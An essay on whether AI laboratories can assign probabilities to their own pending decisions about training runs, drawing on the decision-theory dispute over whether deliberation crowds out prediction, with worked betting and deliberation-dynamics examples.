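# Whether AI developers can predict the systems they are deciding to build

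## What a laboratory decides and what it can only forecast

Companies that build large AI models regularly forecast what their future models will do. They predict when a model will gain a certain ability and estimate dangers before training starts, and European rules now call for such forecasts from some of them. But the future models depend in part on choices these companies have yet to make. Decision theorists, who study rational choice, have long disputed whether a person who is still making up her mind can sensibly put a probability on what she will choose. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn held that she cannot, or at least should not. If they are right, the people deciding what to build cannot give a single figure for what next year's model will do, even though an analyst with no say in the decision can.

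### Choices and their results

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is trained in several stages. In the first, usually the most expensive, training adjusts billions of numbers inside a neural network until the network predicts text well. Later stages turn the network into a usable product, for instance by rewarding the answers that people or automatic graders prefer. The laboratory (the usual word for a company that develops such models) chooses whether to start a training run, how much computing power and what data to use, which later stages to add and, at the end, whether to release the result. The model's abilities and failures, such as how often it makes things up, follow from these choices, but the laboratory does not choose them directly and finds out about them by testing.

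The line between a decision and a forecast depends on how finely one describes the act. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, gives the example of walking from one place to another. One can treat the walk as wholly under the walker's control if one ignores possible hindrances, but once one considers the separate steps, the walk becomes something to which she may assign a probability. Similarly, starting a training run on a given number of chips next month is close to a pure choice. Having a finished model by the summer also requires that the chips work and the training does not go wrong, so it is partly a forecast even when a company announces it as a plan.

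Predicting and deciding also call for different reasons. *Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi 2026) compares a player who predicts that she will lose a match with one who decides to throw it. The first considers evidence, such as her opponent's strength, while the second considers reasons to lose. Both expect to lose, but the first has settled whether she will lose and the second has settled whether to. A research director can face both questions about the next training run. To predict whether it will be large, the director looks at evidence such as the chips on order, the budget, and what the company did last time. To decide whether to make it large, the director considers what a larger model would be good for and what harm it might do.

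*Uncertainty and Control* (Hansson, 2017) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, in which someone lacks knowledge, from agentive uncertainty, in which someone has not yet used their power to decide. A teacher and a student may both be uncertain what grade the student will get, the student because he does not know it and the teacher because she has not yet decided it.

### Terms

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A common way to measure it is with bets. If someone would pay at most 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, her *betting rate* for rain is 0.7, and on this approach so is her credence. An *option* is an act that the person deciding believes is open to her and under her control. *Deliberation* is the period when she is weighing her options and has not settled on one. An *option-credence* is her credence that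 she will choose a particular one of her current options.

A *conditional forecast* is a prediction of what will happen if someone makes a particular choice, for example that the model will probably pass if the training run is large. An *outright forecast* is a prediction of what will happen without assuming that choice, and it treats the choice itself as uncertain.

The *decider* is the person or body with authority over a choice. An *insider* works at the laboratory but does not make that choice, and an *outsider* neither works there nor makes it. The roles depend on the choice, so an engineer who picks the training data is the decider about the data and an insider about the release. Hansson points out that an outsider, who cannot control the decision, always treats it as unknown. An insider also treats that decision as unknown, and is in the student's position but with better information.

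Laboratories are groups, and Hájek (2016) notes in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* that people ascribe beliefs and decisions to groups. A thesis about deliberating agents should therefore cover groups too, and he finds the claim that such agents cannot assign probabilities to their own options especially implausible for them. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, imagine a person who carries a digital assistant that keeps probabilities for her future actions. If owner and assistant together count as the agent, the agent has probabilities for its own options, although the owner alone may have none. A forecasting team that reports to a board could play the assistant's role, so when a laboratory issues a forecast, it matters who inside it produced the number.

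### The crowding-out thesis

Levi claimed that deliberation crowds out prediction, a thesis usually abbreviated to DCOP. Hájek calls it DARC, for "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences". Levi distinguishes a stronger and a weaker version of the thesis in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007).

In the weak form, someone choosing among options should regard each as a serious possibility, meaning that nothing she is certain of rules it out. She may still be certain that she will take exactly one of them. Suppose a director can choose a large, a medium or a small run. If she is already sure that she will not pick the small one, then by the weak form she is deciding only between the other two.

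In the strong form, she should have no probabilities for her options, including combinations such as "large or medium". Levi exempts only the trivial probabilities of 1 that she will take one of the three options and 0 that she will take none. If she gives the large run a probability of 0.6, she satisfies the weak form but violates the strong one.

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, states the weak form slightly differently, as a ban on assigning any option probability 0 or 1. Levi objects that probability 1 can fall short of certainty. For example, in an infinite series of fair coin tosses, the share of heads converges to one half with probability 1, but it could also never converge.

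Both forms concern only the options now under deliberation. A person may say in summer that she is unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. Spohn takes her to mean that she is unlikely to meet a situation in which shorts would be the best choice, such as a warm spell or an offer of 1,000 marks for wearing them. He thinks the remark is out of place once she has to make up her mind. So a board that will decide in March how large a training run to do may, in January, hold a credence of 0.6 that it will choose a large one. It has to give up that figure when it starts to deliberate, even though, as Rabinowicz observes, the evidence for it may remain.

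The boundary between a present and a future choice is often unclear. In Hansson's example, a new gymgoer plans to train twice a week and wonders whether to buy a twelve-month card. If she can decide now on her future visits, the card saves money. If she can only forecast them, she should listen to the consumer adviser who says most beginners don't keep to such plans. A laboratory that orders chips this year for a training run it plans to approve next year faces the same difficulty, because it can treat the approval as part of today's plan or as an uncertain event to forecast.

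Besides Levi and Spohn, the defenders include the economist Itzhak Gilboa and the philosopher Huw Price. In *Can Free Choice Be Known?*, Gilboa advises anyone who formalises choice not to assume that people know what they will choose. Rabinowicz, Hájek and the philosopher James Joyce reject the thesis. In *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions* (2002), Joyce argues that beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling and that deliberate choice requires them. Hieronymi disputes even the weak form, because someone can be certain that she will take a job and still have to decide to take it. The defenders argue mainly from bets on one's own decisions and from the claim that probabilities for those decisions play no part in making them. Their critics reply that a decider has evidence about herself like anyone else. Liu and Price think much of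 the dispute is about what to call a credence.

### A large run or a small one

Suppose that a laboratory must choose between a large training run and a small one, and that everyone agrees on two conditional forecasts. After a large run the model would pass a certain test with probability 0.7, and after a small run with probability 0.2. An outsider thinks the laboratory will choose the large run with probability 0.6. Her outright forecast that the model will pass is

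0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.42 + 0.08 = 0.50.

The director making the choice accepts the 0.7 and the 0.2. But if she holds the strong form of the thesis, she has no value to use in place of the 0.6, so she can't calculate the answer. She can say only that it lies between 0.2 and 0.7.

The director can still forecast the chance of passing given a large run, even though she has no probability for the large run itself. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who worked out in the 1920s how to measure belief by choices among bets, wrote that a degree of belief in q given p is "evidently possible to have without a definite degree of belief in p", in a passage that Liu and Price quote. Textbooks, however, usually define her conditional probability as the probability of a large run and a pass, divided by the probability of a large run, which she lacks. Rabinowicz's remedy is to require only that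 her figures could form part of some complete and consistent set of probabilities. They could, since any probability for the large run between 0 and 1 would complete them. To choose, she needs only to compare what a 0.7 chance of passing is worth at the cost of a large run with what a 0.2 chance is worth at the cost of a small one.

She might try to skip the sum and simply judge that the model has an even chance of passing. Spohn showed in 1977 why this does not help. Anyone who holds the two conditional figures and an outright one has thereby fixed the probability of the choice:

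P(large) = (P(pass) − P(pass, given small)) / (P(pass, given large) − P(pass, given small)).

With her numbers this is (0.50 − 0.2) / (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.6, which is the option-credence she was not supposed to have. Even giving a narrower range for the chance of a pass constrains that credence. If she says that chance is at most 0.6, she implies that the chance of a large run is at most 0.8. Spohn concluded that a theory without probabilities for acts must also do without outright probabilities for anything that depends on those acts.

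Reasoning backwards from the result to the run also uses the outsider's credence of 0.6 in a large run. If she learns only that the model passed, she raises that credence to 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84; if she learns that it failed, she lowers it to 0.18 / 0.50 = 0.36. Rabinowicz points out that conditional probabilities in both directions together determine the unconditional ones. Someone who held 0.7, 0.2, 0.84 and 0.36 would have to give the large run 0.6, so the director has to do without 0.84 and 0.36.

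Hájek objects to the thesis on the grounds that these gaps spread. In his example, a man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and he believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Any credence that she will worry is then also a credence that he will go to Iraq, so the thesis rules it out, even though he isn't deliberating about whether she will worry. Looser connections also cause trouble for the thesis. If his credence that he will go somewhere on holiday is 0.9, his credence that he will go to Italy can be at most 0.9, which already limits his credence about one of his options.

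The gap also narrows when the decision has less effect on the result. Suppose newspapers will report on the laboratory's model with probability 0.9 if it passes the test and 0.1 if it fails, and the size of the run affects their reporting only through the test result. The chance of a report is then 0.66 after a large run and 0.26 after a small one, a range of 0.40, compared with 0.50 for the test itself. If the model would pass some easier test with probability 0.9 after either run, the director can give a single forecast of 0.9 without implying anything about her choice. How much the thesis restricts a forecaster therefore depends on how far the result varies with the decisions still open.

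Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, are not troubled that a gap in the decider's credences spreads to whatever depends on the decision. They compare the decider to a detective, Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, met new evidence at lunch and is now thinking it over. For the moment she has no settled credence about the butler's guilt, and so none about whether he will strike again. They argue that such gaps are ordinary for anyone who takes time to update. That seems a fair reply for a short decision, such as choosing wine at dinner, but a laboratory may argue over its next training run for months while other people want its forecast.

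### Possibility, use and accuracy

Three questions about the director's missing 0.6 are easy to run together, and real cases can give them different answers.

One question is whether a decider can assign probabilities to her own options while she deliberates. Spohn writes as if the idea were absurd. Levi's view is milder than his slogan suggests. He allows that she could, but calls these probabilities a "useless epiphenomenon" as far as deliberation goes.

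That answers a separate question, whether the credence is of any use to her. In *Deliberation and Prediction*, a reply to Hájek, Vavova states the thesis in terms of use, as the claim that a deliberator should not take into account predictions of what she is likely to do. The director's 0.6 may not help her pick a run, but it would still be useful to a colleague who has to prepare safety tests for whichever model results.

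Forecasts should also be accurate, so that over many forecasts, about seven in ten of the events someone gives 0.7 happen. *Does Deliberation Limit Prediction?* (Askell 2019) raises the possibility that even full information about a free agent and her situation would not always be enough to predict what she will do. The decider has an advantage in forecasting her own choice that has little to do with insight. If she says the run will be large and then orders a large run, she makes her own forecast true. Ordering the run does not make her 0.7 for the test accurate in the same way. Once she has ordered the large run, nobody will find out whether the 0.2 was right.

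## Levi's and Spohn's argument from bets on one's own decision

The best-known argument for the strong form starts from the practice of measuring credences with bets. Ramsey defended this practice by pointing out that people bet all the time without noticing. In one of his examples, which Liu and Price quote, anyone who goes to the station is betting that a train will run. If the method works for trains, someone could also ask the laboratory director what she would pay for a bet on her own choice.

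### The director's bet

Suppose training the larger model is worth 10 to her after all costs, and not training it, which leaves the laboratory with the small run, is worth 6. These numbers measure value to her rather than dollars, so an extra 1 is worth the same to her however much she already has. Someone offers her a bet that pays 1 if she trains the larger model and nothing if she doesn't. The price of the bet is P, whether or not she trains the model. She has to decide whether to train the model and whether to take the bet, which gives her four combinations.

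| What she does | Value at price P | Value at a price of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Trains and buys the bet | 11 − P | 10.10 |
| Trains and refuses the bet | 10 | 10 |
| Does not train and buys the bet | 6 − P | 5.10 |
| Does not train and refuses the bet | 6 | 6 |

If the bet costs 0.90, she does best to train and buy it, which gains her 0.10 over training without it. At 0.99 the gain is 0.01. At 1 it is zero, and above 1 she should train without buying the bet. The highest price she should pay is therefore 1, so her betting rate is 1. It would still be 1 if training were worth only 6.1 and she had wavered all week.

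A bet that pays 1 if she does *not* train is worthless to her. If she bought it and didn't train, she would get at most 7, but she can get 10 by training without it, so her betting rate for not training is 0.

Levi contrasts the director with a colleague who cannot choose the run. If the colleague's credence that the larger model will go ahead is 0.6, he should pay up to 0.6 for the bet, because he can only take it or leave it. His own preference makes no difference unless he is prone to wishful thinking. The director's price depends on what she prefers, because she can win the bet by choosing the larger model.

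*Towards a Unified Belief Structure in Games with indeterminate probabilities* (2013) gives a more everyday example, in which Jones is choosing between an Italian and a French restaurant. If he will pay anything for a bet that he eats Italian, he will eat Italian, so his betting rate can only be 1 or 0. Liu and Price compare a person's bets to a bank of on/off switches, whose settings let an observer work out her credences. But a bet on how she will set one of those switches just adds a reward to one setting, so it may show what she prefers but can't show how sure she was.

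### Spohn's version

In 1977, Spohn had used bets differently, remarking that a person's readiness to bet on her own act depends on what she would gain and not on the odds. He gave the point only a few lines, and Rabinowicz later worked it out with numbers.

The interesting bets for the director are those on not training. She prefers training by 4, so not training becomes the better choice only if a bet on it brings her a net gain (the payout minus the price) of more than 4.

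| Payout if she does not train | Price | Price as a share of payout | Net gain | Value of buying and not training | Does she buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 20% | 0.4 | 6.4 | No |
| 50 | 10 | 20% | 40 | 46 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.99 | 6.99 | No |
| 50 | 45 | 90% | 5 | 11 | Yes |

If the two bets were about rain and each cost a fifth of its payout, she would want both when her credence in rain was above 0.2 and neither when it was below. When the bets are on her own choice, she refuses the one that pays 0.5 and buys the one that pays 50. She also refuses a bet priced at 1% of its payout and accepts another priced at 90%. Since no ratio of price to payout separates the bets she takes from the bets she refuses, Spohn infers that she has no betting rate for her act.

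Levi finds a betting rate of 1 or 0 where Spohn finds none, and the difference comes from the size of the payout. Rabinowicz calls a price fair if the director would be willing either to buy or to sell the bet at that price, and a betting rate requires a single fair price. For a bet that pays 1 if she trains, that price is 1. If the same bet paid 50, she would buy it for anything up to 50. But she would also sell it for 5, because she could then not train, owe nothing and keep the 5, which would leave her with 11. She would take either side at any price from 5 to 49, so there is no single fair price. Her betting rate is therefore 1 or 0 when the payout is too small to change her mind, and she has none when the payout is more than 4. Neither size of payout produces a rate like 0.6. Spohn himself describes the usual test as one with small stakes. With small stakes, the director would refuse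 every bet on not training, and he would get Levi's result.

### From a betting rate to a rule with nothing to exclude

So far the argument is about prices. To get from there to the crowding-out thesis, Levi adds some claims about belief and choice. He calls an option *admissible* if the rules of rational choice permit it. If the rule is to choose whatever is worth most, then training is admissible and not training is inadmissible. As Levi restated it in 2007, the argument goes roughly like this:

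1. If the director has a credence that she will train, it equals her betting rate.
2. Her betting rate is 1, so she is certain that she will train.
3. By the weak form of the thesis, an option she is certain she will not take is not available to her.
4. Training is therefore her only available option, and it is also the only admissible one.
5. The same reasoning applies to every decision, so the rules of choice never exclude an available option.
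6. But rules of choice ought to exclude something at least some of the time.
7. She should therefore not have such a credence.

Levi thinks these rules are meant for policing oneself, which a person can't do with a rule that has nothing to forbid. He calls the result "death to any non trivial account of rational choice". He doesn't call it a contradiction, since someone could consistently believe that she never has more than one option, but he thinks that is too much to accept for the sake of a credence.

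Levi extends the argument to ties. Suppose the director has a third option, a medium run that is also worth 10. She should pay up to 1 for a bet that she will choose either the large run or the medium one. By the same steps, she is then certain not to choose the small run, and both remaining options are admissible. Levi says the tie doesn't determine how much she should pay for a bet on the large run alone.

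Rabinowicz had argued that it does. If someone offers her only the bet on the large run, at 0.99, she can have 10.01 by buying it and choosing the large run. If someone offers her only the bet on the medium run, she can get the same amount by buying that bet and choosing the medium run. Her betting rate would be 1 for each, and these can't both be credences, since she knows she will choose only one of the two. Levi answers that nobody rational would pay the full payout for both bets. That is true if she gets both offers together, but it doesn't explain why his method should reveal her credence when she prefers the large run and not when she likes the two equally. The bet seems instead to tip her towards whichever run it is on.

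Inferring certainty from a betting rate of 1 is also questionable, because Levi himself insists that probability 1 can fall short of certainty. He says the director would pay exactly the full payout, not an infinitesimal amount less. But anyone who keeps to ordinary numbers, without infinitesimals, would also pay the full payout for a bet on the outcome of Levi's endless coin tosses, which Levi does not count as certain. This problem matters little when there are only two options, and Rabinowicz does not press it.

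### Whether the bet can be judged on its own

Rabinowicz's main objection is that Levi shows only that the director should be willing to train and buy the bet as a package. It doesn't follow that she should be willing to buy the bet by itself. Rabinowicz compares her to a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle, who is prepared to change lanes and accelerate but shouldn't accelerate if he doubts whether he will change lanes.

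Suppose the director thinks there is a 0.9 probability that she will train if she buys the bet. At a price of 0.99, the package is still worth 10.01, but the bet judged separately pays 0.9 on average, for an expected loss of 0.09. Full control over the run doesn't remove her doubt, because she can be sure that the run will start if she decides on it and still be unsure whether she will decide on it after buying the bet.

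Rabinowicz makes a related point against Spohn. The director buys the large bet on not training because she expects that she will then not train. If she expects this because she is certain of her own rationality, and she can work out what is rational, then she is certain which option she will take, and the weak form rules out such certainty. Spohn would then be defending the strong form with a premise that contradicts the weak form, and Rabinowicz assumes he did not intend to do so.

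In his 2007 reply, Levi says that buying the bet and training is one of her options. To regard something as an option is to believe that it will happen if one chooses it, so she cannot doubt that she will train if she chooses to buy and train. If she considers the bet apart from the choice of run, she is treating the run as something to predict, as her colleague does, and Levi agrees that she may then have a credence of 0.6. Rabinowicz had asked what bet on training she would take, "period". Levi thinks this question has no answer, because what she should pay depends on what she knows and controls when she gets the offer.

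Levi seems to have the stronger position in this exchange when the director decides about the bet and the run at the same time. Rabinowicz had partly conceded this in 2002, when he allowed that two choices one person makes at the same moment may really be a single choice. If she buys the bet in the morning and decides about the run in the afternoon, the run is still a future choice when she bets, and Levi has no objection to credences about future choices.

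But the reply also changes Levi's position. He now holds that a betting rate for an option under deliberation, if there is one, does not reveal a degree of belief. In a footnote he says the argument always depended on the assumption that credence and betting rate coincide, though he had not said so in print. Without that assumption, the director can coherently have a credence of 0.6 that she will train. But she can't use it to work out what a bet, or anything else, is worth to her, which is why Levi calls it useless. That judgment depends on Spohn's separate claim that such probabilities play no part in choosing.

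Rabinowicz starts from much the same facts but gives up the link between credences and betting rates instead. He thinks the clearest reason is that the offer of a bet can itself change the credence. Before hearing of any bet, the director might think it only 0.1 likely that she will not train. Then someone offers to sell her, for 10, a bet that pays 50 if she does not train. She now expects to buy the bet and not train, so her credence in not training rises sharply. Her reaction to the offer therefore can't be used to measure her earlier credence.

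Rabinowicz points out that if this reasoning ruled out credences about the options a person is now choosing between, it would also rule out credences about choices in the distant future. If the director bet today on her own decision about next year's training run, the bet would give her a motive when she came to decide. Few people want to conclude that nobody can predict their own choices a year ahead. Hájek also objects that Spohn's argument makes no reference to deliberation and so should cover future acts too. To avoid this result, Rabinowicz considers a bet that the director forgets as soon as she has bought it, although it stays in force. Such a bet would give her no motive, so the price she would pay for it could measure her credence about next year's choice. It would not help with a choice she is making now, because she would have no time to forget it.

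### Certainty of choosing well

Hájek uses an example about sleep to reject the link between credence and betting rate. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, since he does so every night. Given a bet that pays a million dollars if he falls asleep, he becomes much less confident, because he imagines himself still awake at 5 a.m., panicking about the money. Nobody would conclude from this that before the bet he had no credence about falling asleep.

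A bet interferes even more directly in the director's case than in the sleeper's, because she can order the run, whereas the sleeper can't simply decide to fall asleep. Some interference is common. Rabinowicz mentions that if a stranger offers a bet on an event outside one's control, one may suspect that the stranger knows something. Theorists deal with this by imagining a bookmaker who has no inside information, or offers that come up at random. That makes the test work for rain but not for the director, who can order the run she has bet on however little the bookmaker knows.

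Hájek adds that Levi himself declined to infer beliefs from bets in another dispute. Some philosophers argue that anyone who doesn't revise her credences by the standard rule will accept a series of bets that she considers individually fair but that together are sure to lose her money. Levi answered in 1988 that she would foresee the loss and refuse some of the bets. If so, she refuses bets that are fair given her credences, which she would not do if her credences were simply her betting rates. Joyce also blames Levi's conclusion on a flawed model of how to measure belief. In a passage that Liu and Price quote, he grants that wagers can't elicit credences about one's own decision in the usual way, but he thinks this shows only that they are hard to measure.

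Hájek also objects to the steps after the betting rate. His version of the argument assumes that a rational agent is certain she will choose rationally, and he sees no reason why she should be, since rational people "need not be smug". A director who has changed her mind at the last minute before might be only 95% sure that she will follow her own reasoning this time, and she may not even be certain that she will choose at all. Levi would reply that he derives this certainty from the bets and doesn't assume it. But then the certainty has no support unless credences are equated with betting rates.

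Even if the director is certain that she will choose the better option, Hájek says, she may not yet know which option that is. This is probably the most damaging of the objections, because she arrives at the table's values of 10 and 6 only at the end of her deliberation. Halfway through, she has only rough estimates, and she might think it 0.6 likely that training will turn out to be worth more. If she has to take or leave the bet at that point, at a price of 0.90, she should expect to lose 0.30 by buying it and continuing to deliberate. She could guarantee the payout by resolving to train immediately, but she would be giving up the rest of her deliberation for a gain of 0.10. If the offer stays open until she has finished, she will wait, and then she will pay up to 1. Levi's betting rate of 1 therefore applies only once she already knows which option is better.

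Hájek imagines Levi answering that an ideally rational agent sees at once which options are admissible. But such an agent wouldn't need to deliberate, so the slogan would have to be "rationality crowds out deliberation."

A director who knows that training is better, and is certain she will choose it, can still cancel the run. Cancelling is available to her in the ordinary sense of the word, and the rule to choose the most valuable option still excludes it. Levi needs "available" to mean compatible with everything she is certain of. Rabinowicz accepts that usage for the sake of argument but calls it controversial. He thinks it more plausible that an option is closed to someone who believes she would not take it even after thinking it over. A director who is sure she will train only because she doesn't plan to reconsider could still regard cancelling as open.

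### What her price does measure

Neither side disputes the arithmetic of the bets. If a credence is just a disposition to choose among bets, as in Ramsey's model, Liu and Price are right that the director has no credence strictly between 0 and 1 for a choice she is now making. If a credence is instead a state of mind that bets usually reveal, she may have such a credence even though her bets don't reveal it. Levi's argument about empty rules doesn't show which view is correct, because he assumes that her credence equals her betting rate.

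Rabinowicz looks for a kind of bet that would reveal the director's credence of 0.6 that she will train. The director commits to a price for a bet that pays 1 if she trains, and the other party then decides whether she must buy or sell the bet. She doesn't know which the other party will choose, so the commitment gives her no reason to train or not to. At a price of 0.5, she expects to gain 0.1 if she buys and lose 0.1 if she sells. At 0.6, she expects to break even either way. If she judges the commitment by the worse of its two expected results, 0.6 is the only price she will accept.

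He admits that this would hardly ever work in practice, since any hint about which side she will get would give her a motive. It also works only if she considers the commitment apart from the run. If she can choose the two together, as Levi has her do with an ordinary bet, she will accept only a price of 1. At that price she can avoid a loss on either side by training, whereas at 0.6 she would lose 0.4 if she trained and had to sell.

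The same arithmetic applies to bets on what the model will do. The outsider in the earlier example, whose outright forecast of a pass was 0.50, should pay up to 0.50 for a bet that pays 1 if the model passes. The director should pay up to 0.70, the chance of a pass after a large run, because she can buy the bet and then order that run. Her price is the conditional forecast for the run she prefers. A colleague who treated it as an outright forecast would overlook the chance that she chooses the small run.

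If the payout is large enough, her price no longer indicates even that. Suppose a bet pays 50 if the model *fails*. With a small run, the probability of failure is 0.8, so the bet would be worth 40 to her on average, and buying it and ordering the small run would bring her 46 minus the price. She should buy the bet at any price up to 36 and order the small run, although without the bet she would have trained the larger model.

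## Whether probabilities for one's own choices have evidence behind them or any use

Spohn has a simpler argument, without bets, against giving the director a credence about which run she will choose. The larger run is still worth 10 to her and the small one 6. Those values already take account of what each run would probably lead to and how much she would like the results, so she would pick the larger run whether her credence that she would do so was 0.9 or 0.1. Nobody could work out that credence from her choices or preferences, and Spohn thinks a model of decision should contain only the beliefs and desires that show up in these.

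Hájek replies that a state of mind can exist even if it is useless for choosing. He quotes a parallel from the philosopher Edward Elliott. In standard decision theory, how much someone likes events she cannot influence makes no difference to her choices. The director may want her football team to win on Saturday, even though this has no bearing on her decision about the training run. Hájek also denies that option-credences are useless, because some theories of choice rely on them.

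### Theories that need the credence

In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, an act's value is the average value of its possible results, weighted by the probability of each result given the act. Jeffrey defines that probability as the probability of the act and the result together, divided by the probability of the act, so the formula needs a credence that the director will choose the large run. But any nonzero credence would do, since a credence of 0.6 gives 0.42 / 0.60, a credence of 0.1 gives 0.07 / 0.10, and both equal 0.7. Spohn rejected Jeffrey's model because it contains probabilities for acts, and proposed starting from the probabilities of results given acts. Hájek would also rather treat conditional probabilities as basic. Jeffrey's formula is therefore weak evidence that the director needs an option-credence.

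The credence matters more if her choice is a sign of something that affects the result. Causal decision theory values an act by what it would bring about, not by what it indicates. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, discusses an example by the philosopher Andy Egan. Someone is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. A brain lesion gives most people who have it the nerve to shoot, but it also makes their hands tremble, so they miss and suffer for it. The more likely she thinks she is to shoot, the more likely she should think it is that she has the lesion, and the worse shooting looks.

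The director could face the same problem. Suppose her plan for the large run may contain a flaw that she has overlooked. The run is worth 16 if the plan is sound and −4 if it is flawed, while the small run is worth 6 either way. Directors who overlook flaws tend to be overconfident, and 70% of them order the large run, compared with 10% of the others. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a flaw. These are Joyce's numbers with 6 added to each value, and they give

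value of the large run = 0.7 × 16 + 0.3 × (−4) = 10,

credence in the large run = 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28.

The large run looks better by 4, as before. But if she became sure that she would order it, the chance of a flaw would rise to 0.21 / 0.28 = 0.75, and the small run would look better because the large run would be worth only 1. If she became sure that she would order the small run, the chance of a flaw would fall to 0.125, and the large run would look better because it would be worth 13.5.

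Spohn could still do without the 0.28. He allows only probabilities given each act. If she uses 0.75 for a flaw given the large run and 0.125 given the small one, the large run is worth 1 and the small run 6, so she orders the small one. Causal decision theorists object that ordering the large run would not cause a flaw in the plan. They think she should use her overall credence in a flaw, which depends on how likely she thinks she is to order the large run.

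### Deliberation in rounds

In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*, Skyrms (1990) treats this kind of deliberation as a series of small adjustments. The director begins with a probability for each option. In each round she calculates what each option is worth and averages these values, weighted by her current probabilities. She then shifts probability towards the options worth more than the average. If she learns something about the flaw from the shift, she recalculates.

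Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, takes a rule for the size of the shift from evolutionary game theory. The director multiplies each option's probability by its value and divides by the probability-weighted average value of the options. The average starts at 0.28 × 10 + 0.72 × 6 = 7.12, so her new probability for the large run is 0.28 × 10 / 7.12 = 0.39. If she keeps the probabilities of a flaw given each option fixed at 0.75 and 0.125, the overall chance of a flaw rises to 0.37 and the value of the large run falls to 8.58.

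| | Credence in the large run | Credence in a flaw | Value of the large run | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.28 | 0.30 | 10.00 | 7.12 |
| After one round | 0.39 | 0.37 | 8.58 | 7.02 |
| After two rounds | 0.48 | 0.43 | 7.49 | 6.71 |
| After three rounds | 0.54 | 0.46 | 6.80 | 6.43 |
| Where it settles | 0.60 | 0.50 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

She stops at 0.60, because both runs are then worth 6 and she has no reason to shift further. Joyce thinks she should not act on the original comparison of 10 with 6. It favours the large run only while she thinks she is unlikely to order it. Once she notices that she prefers the large run, she has evidence that she may well order it. At 0.60 she has used everything she knows, and he thinks she may then rationally choose either run.

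In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) starts from the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions, and reaches a similar theory that he calls deliberational decision theory. As Hájek explains it, a decision can consist of the probabilities at which deliberation settles, even if none is close to 0 or 1. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) objects that in many of these cases the proposal relies on miscalculated expected values, and tentatively prefers Joyce's version.

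These theories give probabilities for one's own choices a use only in unusual problems. If no flaw is connected with her choice, the values of the two runs stay at 10 and 6 throughout. Someone who starts with a probability of 0.60 for the better run then moves to 0.71, 0.81 and 0.87 without learning anything. In a passage that Harper quotes, Skyrms calls deliberation trivial in such cases, since one can calculate which option is best and take it. Harper complains that the evolutionary rule lacks this shortcut. In one of his games, a player is still at 0.995 after eight rounds, although nothing relevant has changed since the first.

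It is also doubtful whether the numbers along the way are forecasts. *Deliberation Dynamics*, by the pseudonymous wo (2008), provides an online simulator of the model with a different rule. This rule includes a constant for how cautiously the decider revises her credence. The director's first round takes her from 0.28 to 0.44 if the constant is 10, but only to 0.30 if it is 100. Two directors with the same beliefs and values would report different credences because one changes her mind more slowly.

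The resting point depends on an unsettled question about free will. In the table, the director treats each change in her inclination as evidence about herself and keeps fixed the probability of a flaw given each choice. She could instead keep fixed the probability of each choice given a flaw, reasoning that she is no different from other directors. She would then settle at 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40. Joyce leans towards this second method but says he has no principled argument against the first. He also says that option-credences are predictions during deliberation but are no longer simply predictions when it ends, because they then measure how strongly the decider is drawn to each option. Someone who wants to know what the laboratory will train would learn little from these methods, since one gives 0.60 and the other 0.40.

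Hájek finds another use for option-credences in game theory, where, by standard definitions, every player knows the probabilities of everyone's acts, including her own. But Joyce describes an interpretation by the game theorist Robert Aumann on which the probabilities of one player's acts are the *other* player's beliefs. If a rival laboratory is deciding how to respond to the director, its credence about her run can supply the probability the game requires, and she doesn't need a credence of her own.

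### What she knows about her own choice

A probability for one's own choice could be well founded even if it is of little use in choosing. Ramsey, however, thought that a present choice is not something one gathers evidence about. In a 1929 note that Liu and Price quote, he calls it something "it is within our power to make true or false", rather than something whose truth we are trying to discover. He allowed that a person can ask about her future conduct, "Shall I be able to keep it up?", but only by dissociating herself from the person who will act. Price developed the idea in 2007. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had said that people who are deciding should ignore evidence about what they will do. Price thought that no such evidence exists from their point of view.

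Hájek finds this implausible. Suppose the director has ordered the larger run in six of her last ten such decisions. An outsider could use that record as evidence, and she has it too. She also knows how similar people have chosen, and she may notice a slight inclination of her own that nobody else can detect. Her credence can also respond to events. Hájek imagines an academic who is weighing two job offers when one of the deans raises the salary by $10,000. The academic would naturally think accepting that offer had become more likely, even while still deliberating. Similarly, if a supplier cut the price of chips, the director could think herself more likely to order the larger run.

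Price also argued, in 2012, that a deliberating person has a special authority over her own actions, which overrides any prediction of them. Hájek replies that if she has the best information about what she will do, outsiders are the ones who should have no credence. But the director's authority is more than extra information. If she orders the small run, she makes a new decision rather than showing that she misread her record of six in ten, and the record becomes six in eleven. Price is right that the record doesn't bind her, but that doesn't show she has no evidence.

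A related argument holds that the director cannot consistently deliberate about her choice and predict it, because deliberating requires her to see herself as someone who can act for reasons, while predicting requires her to see herself as an object that causes push around. Hájek, who takes the argument from the philosopher Jennie Louise, denies that prediction involves any such attitude. A colleague may predict the director's choice by imagining how the reasons look to her, and so treat her as an agent throughout.

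### A belief that supplies its own evidence

In the passages of his 2002 paper that Liu and Price quote, Joyce gives a different account of where the evidence comes from. He distinguishes deciding to do something from doing it. If the director believes that she controls the run, her evidence about it consists of her evidence about her decision and her belief that deciding on the run will bring it about. Her beliefs about her decisions can also be self-fulfilling, in that if she becomes certain that she has decided on the large run, then she has decided on it.

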